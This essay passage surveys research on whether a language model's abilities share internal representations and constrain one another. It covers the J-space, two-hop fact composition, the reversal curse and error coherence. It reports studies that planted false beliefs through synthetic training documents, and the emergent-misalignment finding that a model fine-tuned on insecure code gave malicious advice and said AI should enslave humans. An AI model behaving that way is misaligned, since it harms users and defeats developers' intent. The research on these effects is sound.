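None of these studies found a jump across many unrelated abilities in a real language model, but most were not looking for one and tested only a few abilities at a time. Training many networks of the same size with different random seeds would allow a more direct check. Suppose that each of two abilities, arithmetic and unscrambling words, appears in half of the networks. If the abilities arise independently, about a quarter of the networks will have both. If one event produces both, nearly half will,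 though this could also happen if the abilities only share a cause.

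## Whether different abilities use shared representations inside one model

Test scores can't show whether abilities share mechanisms or merely improve together, so researchers also look inside models. At each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads the list and adds to it, and the final version determines the next token. Researchers treat the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and look for directions, called features, that represent concepts such as France or the past tense.

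Researchers can find a feature with a probe. For example, they record the residual stream on many texts about France and many about other countries, then look for a direction that separates the two sets of recordings. They can also use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each recording from a few directions in a large dictionary. Researchers can train it without choosing a concept first, and then work out what each direction stands for.

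Finding a feature shows that the information is there, but the model may not use it. Researchers therefore remove the feature (ablation), strengthen it (steering) or swap it for another, then let the rest of the model run. If the output changes as expected, and a random change of the same size has no such effect, the model was probably using the feature. Evidence of sharing also requires that the same change affect several abilities. These tests can still mislead, because a strong enough change may break the model.

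### One concept in several languages

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. When Anthropic asked the model for the opposite of "small" in different languages, the same features for smallness and for opposites became active each time. They triggered a feature for largeness, which the model then translated into the language of the question.

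In causal tests described in an online review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, researchers replaced the model's internal features for "opposite" with those for "synonym", "small" with "hot", or one language with another, and the answers changed to match. The synonym swap required about four times the usual strength in every language, which suggests that the languages used the same feature.

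Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice as large a proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did. The opposite result might have seemed more likely, because a larger network has more room for duplicate features for different languages. However, the comparison covers only two models, which may also have differed in their training.

Sharing across languages does not depend on English being the main language. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) varied the proportion of English in the training text and reported that shared circuits formed even when no language dominated. Still, sharing across languages is an easy case, because finding the opposite of "small" is the same task in English and French, whereas law and cooking have much less in common.

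### How researchers found the J-space

The most detailed evidence on different tasks comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic. They mainly studied the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and asked whether training had produced something like a global workspace, the limited shared store that some psychologists and neuroscientists believe human thought relies on.

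They started by looking for directions that make the model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated how a slight change in the residual stream $h_\ell$ at position $t$ would alter the final layer at that position and every later position $t'$. They then averaged the result over many positions and 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t.$$

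Multiplying a residual stream by this matrix and then applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of words the model is disposed to output. The method is called the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a matrix of derivatives. Averaging over many texts removes connections specific to one text.

The lens gives one direction per layer for each token in the model's vocabulary. The J-space is the set of vectors formed by adding positive amounts of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for less than 10 percent of the variation in the residual stream.

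Gurnee and colleagues gave the model the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens listed "spider", a word that was in neither the sentence nor the answer. When they swapped only the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a similar hidden step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

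Swapping the animals took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the numbers, so the model seems to have used the animal before it had worked out the number. If the direction for "spider" simply contained some of the direction for "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

The researchers also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the residual stream. They found a direction for each hidden concept without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part typically accounted for only 10 to 15 percent of the variation, yet swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61 percent of 90 questions. Swapping the outside part did so in 28 percent, and in only 6 percent when they kept the concept's J-space part fixed.

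### One change with several consequences

The most direct test of sharing between abilities is to use the same swap on different questions. Gurnee and colleagues swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and all three answers changed to the right ones for China. This is mutual constraint on a small scale, because one change altered several answers consistently.

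The full test of these swaps covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four kinds of question for each. The swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 40 percent, and in 101 at double strength. They worked most reliably for countries and poorly for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may not find the directions the model uses for them.

Many tasks don't rely on the J-space. In another experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then said the language was French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could tell when someone had inserted a French sentence.

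The lens listed "Spanish" about equally often in all of these tasks, so someone who had only read the lens, without swapping anything, might have concluded that the tasks all used the same representation of the language.

The model can also bring information into the J-space when a task requires it. When it continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, although the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not change where the model broke its lines.

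A broader test removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. In the strongest version, accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell to nearly zero. Multiple-choice knowledge questions and judgements of whether a text was positive or negative were almost unaffected. Performance on summaries, analogies, translation and sonnets dropped well below that of the unaltered Haiku 4.5. Performance on school mathematics fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because the written text could hold the intermediate results.

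### How much it resembles a workspace

The J-space has some of the features in global workspace theory and lacks others.

| Feature of the theory | Evidence in the model |
|---|---|
| **Contents available to many processes** | In the middle layers, the next layer amplifies J-space directions up to about ten times as much as random ones |
| **Limited capacity** | About 25 directions are active at once, but only about six unrelated words from a list |
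| **All-or-nothing entry** | When an input is a blend of two countries, the middle layers settle on one of them |
| **Separate specialised modules** | No clear evidence |
| **Feedback loops** | None while the model computes a token, though it can reread its own text |

Some attention heads seem to specialise in copying J-space contents from one position to another. In one experiment, researchers inserted a concept into the model and asked what it detected. With all heads active, the model named the concept in 54 percent of trials. This fell to 9 percent when they disabled the 1 percent of middle-layer heads that did the most copying. Disabling the same number of random heads did not lower the rate.

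Anthropic invited outside researchers to respond, and their replies in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* were mostly enthusiastic. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the brain-based version of global workspace theory, called the finding a landmark because it gives researchers a testable, mechanistic version of the theory. They were especially interested that the structure had emerged from training, but said that an early draft had not demonstrated all-or-nothing entry. Anthropic then added the experiment with blended countries, which they accepted as evidence of a limited capacity, though perhaps not with the same limits as in people. They still saw large differences from the brain, including that the model lacks self-sustaining activity and lasting memories of events.

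Patrick Butlin and his co-authors, who study possible consciousness in AI, are more cautious in their commentary about whether the J-space is a single thing. They accept that the model has a privileged set of representations that it can report and reason with, but suggest that some might serve arithmetic and others creative writing, with little influence between the two groups. They add that the lens picks out directions with large effects on later output, which makes the wide influence of those directions less surprising. The possibility of separate groups matters for the wake-up hypothesis because many separate channels could pass all the tests on single concepts without forming one integrated system.

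Neel Nanda, who leads research on how language models work internally at Google DeepMind, was persuaded that models have a kind of working memory. He and two junior researchers tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from another company. He reports in his commentary that they replicated the multilingual results but not those on poetry and arithmetic, perhaps because they made mistakes or because the model was weaker. On questions with a hidden step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the step, so the replication doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that pairs such as France and Paris have closely related directions.

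Gurnee and colleagues found the J-space in a model that had only been pretrained, so learning to predict text was enough to produce it. This is good evidence that a network can learn part of what designers of cognitive architectures build by hand. But engineers had already provided the residual stream, a channel that every layer can read from and write to, and training developed a common format for it.

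### Agreement between different models

Another argument for shared representations comes from similarities between models. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), it holds that as models grow and improve, their internal representations converge on one that reflects the statistical structure of the world. The name alludes to Plato's idea that people perceive only shadows of reality. In the hypothesis, pictures and texts are the shadows, and a good enough model of either would recover the same world.

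To test whether two models represent things similarly, researchers give them the same items and check whether both place the same ones close together. For a photograph of a cat, an image model's three nearest neighbours might be a dog, a fox and a tiger. For the photograph's caption, a language model's might be a dog, a tiger and a cushion, so two of the three match. Huh's team found that this overlap increased as models became more capable.

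If separate models converge on one representation because they model the same world, the abilities within a model might converge on one too. That would support the case for scale, but it is a further inference, because the hypothesis compares whole models. Two models could have matching representations even if the abilities within each model didn't share any.

The original evidence has also become weaker. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) examines how similarity scores can rise with model size even if models aren't converging. For example, researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the larger models are more likely to get a high score by chance.

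Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items to estimate how much similarity would arise by chance, then corrected the scores for it. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises their finding that the correction removed most of the growth in overall similarity but not the growth in similarity between near neighbours. As models get larger, they become more alike in which items they place close together, such as cats and dogs, but not in how far apart they place them.

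The correction is disputed. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that applying it to the best match across layers could remove a real trend, which leaves overall convergence an open question. By contrast, *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) concludes from the same work that some of the reported similarity may be spurious correlation. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but acknowledges that there is no agreement on what the models are converging to. For now, the safest conclusion is that different models increasingly represent the same items as near neighbours.

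### The same picture from two networks

A model can perform well without having well-organised internal representations. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared small networks that draw the same picture but are organised very differently inside. Each network calculates a point's colour from its coordinates, and running it on every point produces the picture.

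Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and the software produced variations on them. Over many rounds, one series of choices produced a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent to train another network to draw the same skull. Because the networks' only inputs are coordinates, the researchers could show what each artificial neuron does as a small picture.

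In the Picbreeder network, the neurons corresponded to meaningful parts of the image, and changing one connection could open the mouth while leaving a recognisable skull. Similar changes to the trained network distorted the picture in ways that made little sense. The researchers call the trained network's organisation fractured, because it stores what should be one piece of information in several disconnected places, and entangled, because it mixes things that should be separate. For example, a network that draws the two halves of a face independently has not represented the fact that faces are symmetrical.

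The two outputs were the same, so no test of the finished picture could have revealed the difference. This is a strong argument against inferring integration from performance. It also gives some support to the view that a system's history matters, since the visitors had built the skull through a long series of simpler pictures.

Kumar and colleagues' demonstration is much weaker evidence about large language models. The network they examined was trained on only one picture, so it gained little from representing symmetry in a reusable way. A language model predicts trillions of tokens on a wide range of subjects, so it benefits more from reusing what it learns. Kumar and colleagues suggest that fractured representations may limit how well large models generalise and keep learning, but their demonstration doesn't extend to such models. Researchers couldn't repeat it directly on a language model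 either, because the inputs are text and no single picture can show everything a neuron does.

The evidence from large models is mixed. The swap from France to China suggests that one representation served several kinds of question. But Dehaene and Naccache cite earlier work by Anthropic in which a model's explanation of how it had added two numbers bore little relation to the method it had used. Its knowledge of how to add was apparently separate from its knowledge of how to explain addition, the sort of fracture that Kumar and colleagues describe.

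### How far sharing grows with scale

Sharing appears to increase with scale, but nobody has measured it at enough sizes to say whether it rises smoothly or jumps. The comparison between languages used two models, and the one of J-space swaps used three, with no improvement from Sonnet to Opus. In another J-space experiment, larger models tended to be better at following an instruction to think about one thing while copying out something else. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know how the J-space changes with model size, when it forms during pretraining, or whether it forms gradually.

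Researchers could test this by applying the lens to the saved copies of the Pythia models and recording how often a single swap changes the answers to several kinds of question. The wake-up hypothesis predicts a sharp rise in the success rate for many unrelated subjects at about the same time. The test should need little computation, since Nanda notes that the lens works almost as well when calculated from ten texts as from a thousand.

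Integration requires some shared representations, because one ability can use another's result only if the result is in a form it can process. In principle each pair of abilities could have its own translator, but the number of translators would grow roughly with the square of the number of abilities. The same problem arises when every pair of processes is linked directly instead of through a shared store.

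Sharing representations is not enough to combine abilities, because an ability may not use a representation that is available to it. The swap from Spanish to French changed a representation that several tasks could have used, but the model kept writing in Spanish. Similarly, a model might use one representation of a bridge to plan routes and estimate arrival times, but apply news of the bridge's closure only to the route.

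A swap also lasts only while researchers apply it, and it doesn't change the model's parameters. Training a model on a new fact may change only its answers to questions worded like the training text, even if the concepts involved have shared representations.

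## Whether what a model learns in one place constrains it elsewhere

One test of mutual constraint is to ask a model a question that requires two things it already knows. Suppose a model can name the author of a book 90 percent of the time and give an author's year of birth 80 percent of the time. If it combined the two freely, and its errors on one were unrelated to its errors on the other, it would know the year in which a book's author was born about

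$$0.90 \times 0.80 = 0.72,$$

or 72 percent of the time. If it managed only 40 percent, the shortfall of 32 points would be a measure of missing integration. The estimate is fairly safe even if the errors are related, because the share of cases in which the model knows both facts must lie between 70 and 80 percent.

Many researchers measure the compositionality gap, which is the share of questions a model gets wrong among those for which it knows both of the facts needed. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) gives a small example with 20 pairs of facts and three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models knew nearly every fact but combined only 11 or 12 of the pairs correctly with the first wording of the questions. They often stopped halfway, for example answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

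### Facts in reverse

A model that learns a fact stated in one order may even fail to recall it in the reverse order. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained models on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The largest GPT-3 model supplied the right name 96.7 percent of the time when given the description, but the right description only 0.1 percent of the time when given the name. Smaller versions did no better on reversed questions.

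The pattern was similar for real facts. With ten attempts at each question, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33 percent of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't answer who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was.

Models did not have this trouble when the fact was in the prompt, so they could make the inference but had not made it during training. Reasoning in writing does not easily solve the problem, because the model must retrieve the name Tom Cruise before it can write the fact down in its original order.

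Researchers have since found ways to reduce the problem. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on text in both normal and reversed order while keeping names intact. They argued that more ordinary text would not be enough, because some facts remain rare in any amount of it. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, added sentences that link a name to itself and raised a one-billion-parameter model's success rate on reversed facts from near zero to 50 percent.

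A model that passes the test may still not store the fact as a single entry. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found signs that models whose training had largely cured them of reversal failures stored the two directions of a fact separately. If so, correcting one entry could leave the other wrong. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes this happening when researchers edit a model, and adds that even models that read text in both directions have reversal failures.

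### Joining two or three facts

Larger models are better at joining familiar facts. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) tested models on four tasks, including naming the capital of the country that a park is in. It measured the compositionality gap, which is how often a model fails the combined question despite answering each step correctly. The gap fell from 72 percent at 1 billion parameters to 39 percent at 405 billion in the Llama 3 family, and from 74 percent at 1 billion to 49 percent at 32 billion in OLMo 2. The improvements shrank as the models grew, and Llama 3's gap did not shrink between 70 and 405 billion.

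Newer generations have improved too. In January 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, reported results on questions unlikely to appear in training data, such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. The models had to answer immediately. GPT-4 got about 10 percent of the two-fact questions and 4 percent of the three-fact questions right, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60 and 34 percent. With four facts, every model he tested was at or near chance.

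Scaling may improve one step of a question more than another. According to *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), earlier work found that larger models become better at finding the intermediate item in a two-step question, but hardly any better at using it to find the answer.

A right answer doesn't prove that a model joined two facts. When Khandelwal and Pavlick looked inside a small Llama model that was translating the opposite of an English word into Spanish, they saw the English opposite appear before the Spanish word. When the model gave the birth year of a film's director, they usually found no trace of the director. The model may have linked the film directly to the year, in which case correcting the director's date of birth might not change the answer.

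In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) ruled out such shortcuts by using invented people. They taught models that Russ is married to Hay and, in a separate document, that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of these pairs, training also included a question that combined the two facts, along with its answer. The models, which included GPT-4o, recalled the individual facts about the other 243 pairs very well. For those pairs, they did no better than chance when asked directly for the city where the first person's spouse was born, but they usually got it right when they could write out the steps.

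The same models could combine the two facts if both had appeared in one training document or were in the prompt. They also often succeeded if one of the facts came from pretraining. For instance, after learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite programming language.

One possible explanation is that a transformer's layers run in a fixed order, so it can't use the intermediate item to look up the second fact if that fact is stored in an earlier layer than the first. But Balesni and colleagues trained the first facts into earlier layers and the second facts into later ones, and the models still failed.

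Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a better explanation in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, based on a small transformer they trained on abstract facts. When the network learned a single fact, its lower layers found the answer and its upper layers only passed it on. For a two-fact question, the lower layers found the intermediate item correctly, but the upper layers then had to look up the second fact, which they could do only for facts that had already served as the second step in training.

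The researchers then ran the network through the same layers twice, so that the second pass could use the layers that had found the first fact. With this change, the network joined facts in every combination they tested. This result supports the case for designed architecture, although the researchers added a loop rather than a new module.

*Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) used a harder test, in which the intermediate items had never appeared in a training question that combined two facts. Standard and existing looped networks answered almost none of these questions. Two of three variants of a new design, which passes the intermediate item to the second loop as if it were a word, answered nearly all of them, but only when training rewarded the final answer alone. When the new design was trained to predict every token, as language models are, its accuracy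 rose and then fell, although it could still recall both facts.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. One model was right on 97 percent of single facts. Questions such as when someone's friend was born require combining two facts, so it should have gotten about 94 percent of them right, but it got 1 percent right. Increasing the model's size from 124 million to 774 million parameters made no difference.

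Adding joined facts about some of these people to pretraining raised accuracy on new questions about the same people to as much as 76 percent. Accuracy stayed at 1 or 2 percent for everyone else, and for both groups on three-fact questions. The models had learned links for particular people rather than a general way of joining facts. These are very small models, and Karmim and colleagues leave open whether long documents that mention related facts together could supply the missing practice in joining facts. That might explain why large models do better with well-known facts than with new ones.

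Putting the facts in the prompt does not always help either. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, pretrained 64 models with up to 8 billion parameters on one or two trillion tokens. In one test, the models were given the birth years of three people and told that three others were each born in the same year as one of the first three. They then had to give the birth year of one person in the second group. Most models did about as well as random guessing, which is right a third of the time. The largest transformers reached about 50 percent, but mostly lost this advantage when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text. These models had no training after pretraining, and Allen-Zhu recommends including reasoning examples early in pretraining.

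*How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that distracting statements also reduced models to guessing. When the researchers trained a three-layer transformer on such problems, it guessed for a long time and then abruptly reached 100 percent accuracy. This was a sudden gain in integration, but the network was trained on only this one form of inference.

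Writing out the steps helps because the model can then look up the second fact in the form it learned. In Khandelwal and Pavlick's tests, the gap was 49 percent for GPT-4o and 18 percent for o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation. It was 41 percent for DeepSeek's ordinary model and 31 percent for its reasoning model. The models in each pair also differ in their training, so Balesni and colleagues' comparison of the same model with and without written steps better isolates the effect of writing them out.

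### What an implanted belief reaches

A new belief should also change the model's related beliefs. If a man turns out to have another son, for instance, his other children have a new brother. In 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues assembled 5,000 edits to test this. The leading methods for editing a model's parameters failed to update the related beliefs consistently, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

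*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of giving a large Llama model false beliefs, such as that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers put the claim in a persuasive prompt, edited the model's parameters directly, or trained the model on 40,000 generated documents that were written as if the claim were true. They then gave the model tasks that depended on the belief only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven, or estimating what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance, since an oven's temperature affects how long it lasts.

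Both the prompt and the documents changed these answers, while direct editing often changed only one aspect of the belief. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law even changed its estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars. But the researchers based the documents on a detailed description of a world where the claim was true, and that description included some of the claim's consequences. The model may therefore have learned in training some of the consequences it seemed to work out.

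In another test, a second model argued against the beliefs for four turns. Models that had only read the claim in a prompt often gave it up, while models trained on documents mostly kept it, except when it contradicted basic knowledge. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model to absorb whatever facts appear in a marked part of its prompt. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but models still gave up these beliefs more easily than beliefs instilled by separate training.

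But resistance to challenge is an ambiguous sign of integration, because a well-integrated system should detect that 450°F conflicts with nearly everything else it has learned about baking and correct the mistake. Giving another model, Qwen3-32B, more room to reason and telling it to look for contradictions made almost no difference in tests by Slocum and colleagues. In one transcript, the model's reasoning included the fact that 350°F was common advice, but it still chose 450°F.

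The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. It had two incompatible beliefs, and the wording of the request determined which one it used.

Slocum and colleagues also compared implanted beliefs with ordinary knowledge inside the model. A probe trained to separate true statements from false ones usually classified the implanted claims as true. A stricter probe, trained to find any consistent difference, could distinguish most of them from genuine knowledge, but not the most plausible ones. Even where it succeeded, it might have detected the style of the generated documents rather than disbelief. Document training worked at least as well in larger models as in smaller ones, so scale seems to help implant new beliefs, including false ones.

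### The same question in another format

Some inconsistencies appear without any new training. In 2024 Deqing Fu and colleagues gave models the same problems as text and as pictures. Claude 3 Opus scored 28.7 points lower with pictures, and GPT-4 Turbo 18.7. These models are old, and some of the difference may come from errors in reading the pictures. But in late 2025 Angela van Sprang and colleagues tested 15 models in *Same Content, Different Answers* and found inconsistencies that remained even when the models read the text in the picture correctly.

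Models can also reject their own answers. In 2023 Xiang Lisa Li and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7+8, but then labelled "7+8=15" false. Across several tasks, GPT-4's answers and its judgements of them agreed only 76 percent of the time. Training a smaller model, Alpaca-30B, on examples where its own answers and judgements agreed raised its agreement from 60 to 93 percent, and the improvement extended to new tasks. This gain required training that rewarded consistency, but it didn't require a larger model.

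A model that both understands and generates images offers a stronger test, because learning to do one should improve the other. In 2024 Shengbang Tong and colleagues reported such an effect in MetaMorph, a model that learned to generate images with relatively little training once it could understand them well. Training on either task helped with the other, though training on understanding helped more. In the same year, however, DeepSeek gave its Janus model separate visual encoders for the two tasks, because understanding requires the gist of an image while generation requires its details, and these needs conflict in a shared encoder. The two abilities can apparently help each other without sharing every part of the model.

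### Skills trained in one field

If reinforcement learning on mathematics reliably improved a model's performance on unrelated tasks, that would be strong evidence of integration. In 2025 Maggie Huan and colleagues examined more than 20 open models trained for reasoning and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics did not transfer those gains to other fields. They then trained a single model on mathematics in two ways. The gains from reinforcement learning transferred fairly well, while training on worked solutions often damaged the model's other abilities.

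Transfer also depends on what the model already knows. Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning in six fields. Performance in mathematics, code and science improved even when the training was in other fields, but performance in logic puzzles, simulation and work with tables mostly improved only with training in the same field. The first three fields are common in pretraining text and the others are not, which suggests that the training partly brought out abilities the model already had.

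Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to combine skills. Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught a Llama model invented operations on strings of letters, then rewarded it for solving problems that required two operations in a row. It went on to solve problems that required more than two. The improvement carried over to a different kind of puzzle if the model already knew that puzzle's basic steps. Ordinary training on the same problems did not have these effects.

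In the same year, Yiyou Sun and colleagues tested mathematical skills and found less transfer. Reinforcement learning on two separate skills made a model better at harder versions of each, but hardly better at problems that needed both. Yuan's model had practised combining skills, whereas Sun's had only practised them separately. Karmim and colleagues saw something similar with facts, except that their models never generalised beyond the people in the joined examples.

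### A change of character

The effects of narrow training can spread much further when it changes how a model behaves. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users code with security flaws without telling them. When asked about unrelated matters, the model sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humans, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. About 20 percent of its answers to a selected set of questions were misaligned, meaning contrary to the conduct its developers intended. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a class, so it depended on the assistant's apparent intentions.

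*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises later studies that produced the same effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. A very small change to a model's parameters was enough to produce the effect.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tests how closely a model's honesty is linked to its other behavior. Training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 percent and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56 to 46 percent. The researchers then shifted the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty, which they had found in the original model. Its honesty score rose to between 75 and 79 percent, and its rate of misaligned answers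 fell to between 21 and 24 percent. Making the model more honest also improved its other behavior, though the direction may represent good conduct in general.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment from narrow training spread unevenly across questions, and that a model's internal activity before the training partly predicted the pattern. The training therefore seems to have changed traits that were already connected.

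Emergent misalignment is good evidence that some character traits are unified, but mutual constraint also requires that learning one thing leave unrelated things unchanged. A person can give reckless advice about shares without wanting to enslave anyone. The models linked traits like these that should have stayed separate, although they usually made too few connections between facts. This may be because pretraining text contains many characters whose good or bad traits go together, so a model can adopt a different character more easily than it can work out the consequences of a new fact.

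### Whether larger models err more coherently

If abilities corrected one another's errors, random slips should become rarer. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same questions many times and divided their errors into bias, which is consistent, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Suppose the right answer is 100 and a model says 100 half the time and 120 the other half. Its average answer is 110, so the squared bias is 100. Each answer is 10 away from that average, so the variance is also 100. The total error is 200, and half of it comes from inconsistency. Hägele and colleagues call this share error-incoherence. They mostly used a version of this calculation suited to multiple-choice questions.

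In Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small transformers to imitate a procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned what to aim for sooner than how to pursue it steadily.

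A model can be more reliable than another even when variance makes up a larger share of its error. If a small model has an error of 40, half of it variance, and a larger one has an error of 20, 70 percent of it variance, then variance falls from 20 to 14, and the larger model makes fewer random errors.

Longer reasoning went with less coherent errors in every setting the researchers measured, including in Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. Question difficulty explains only part of this, because longer attempts at the same question were also less coherent, although about equally accurate. Yet giving models a larger reasoning budget usually made errors slightly more coherent, so writing more is probably not the cause by itself. A model may write more when its reasoning has lost direction. Averaging several attempts reduced the variance, as statistics would predict, but an AI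 system acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again.

The study measures whether a model gives the same answer on repeated attempts, which is not quite the same as measuring integration. A model could give the same wrong arrival time on every attempt because it never connects a closed bridge with the length of the journey. But the results are evidence against the idea that larger models will necessarily be more consistent on the problems that are hardest for them.

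### Scale, written reasoning or neither

The table sorts the tests for which researchers have looked at the effects of both scale and written reasoning.

| Test | Larger or newer models | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Reversing a learned fact** | No gain across GPT-3 sizes | Little help unless the fact is in the text |
| **Joining familiar facts** | Clear gains, but diminishing in Llama 3 | Further gains |
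| **Joining newly trained facts** | No gain in small models | Large gains |
| **Applying an implanted belief** | At least as good | Rarely corrects a false belief |
| **Making coherent errors** | Better on easy questions, not on the hardest | Slightly better with a larger budget |

Written reasoning helps most when one step needs the result of the previous one. It helps much less when the model can't retrieve the relevant fact, or retrieves it but doesn't use it to correct conflicting information it has already learned. Scale helps most with knowledge that appears in many contexts in the training data. The remaining failures often become less common with changes to training or design, such as joined examples, rewards for combining skills, or a second pass through the same layers.

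Joining familiar facts comes closest to what the wake-up hypothesis predicts, because models do get better at it with scale. But in the Llama and OLMo families, the gap narrowed by less and less as the models grew, whereas a sudden merger of abilities would have closed most of it at once.

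## Whether the missing functions were learned or added

Written reasoning, which helps models combine facts, is one of several functions that critics said larger models would not acquire. Yann LeCun also listed planning, and Gary Marcus wanted explicit models that a system could update. By late 2026, AI systems had most of these functions in some form. Companies publish little about how they train their models, so the last column of the table is partly a judgement.

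| Function | What was missing in early 2024 | The position in late 2026 | Main source of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deliberate reasoning** | Models mostly answered at once unless a prompt told them to write out steps | Models reason at length before answering | Reinforcement learning |
| **Working memory** | Short text windows, and little memory for images or sound | Longer windows, with summaries of older material | Training and harness |
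| **Long-term memory** | Almost nothing outlasted a session | Notes and files that a model can reread later | Harness |
| **Tool use** | Little skill at combining tools | Models write, run and correct their own programs | Reinforcement learning for the skill, harness for the access |
| **Planning** | Long plans often broke down | Plans of many steps, even in unfamiliar games | Reinforcement learning, helped by the harness |
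| **Perception** | Weak handling of images and sound | Single models that handle text, images and speech, though unevenly | Pretraining on more kinds of data, with new input components |
| **Continual learning** | Parameters frozen after training | Parameters still normally frozen | No general solution yet |

### From a prompt to a trained ability

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on its newest benchmark, describes how reasoning began outside the model and later became part of its training. Chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, started as a technique that outside researchers applied to GPT-3. OpenAI then developed an internal version, and in 2024 it released o1, a model that reasoned this way by itself.

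The effect was clear on ARC-AGI-1, the coloured-grid puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. Models grew enormously over the next five years, but their scores stayed low until o1 and its successor o3. According to the foundation, even the latest models in March 2026 did poorly on the puzzles without reasoning at length. Pretraining gave the models knowledge to reason with, but more pretraining did not teach them to work through unfamiliar puzzles.

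### Ten abilities and one score

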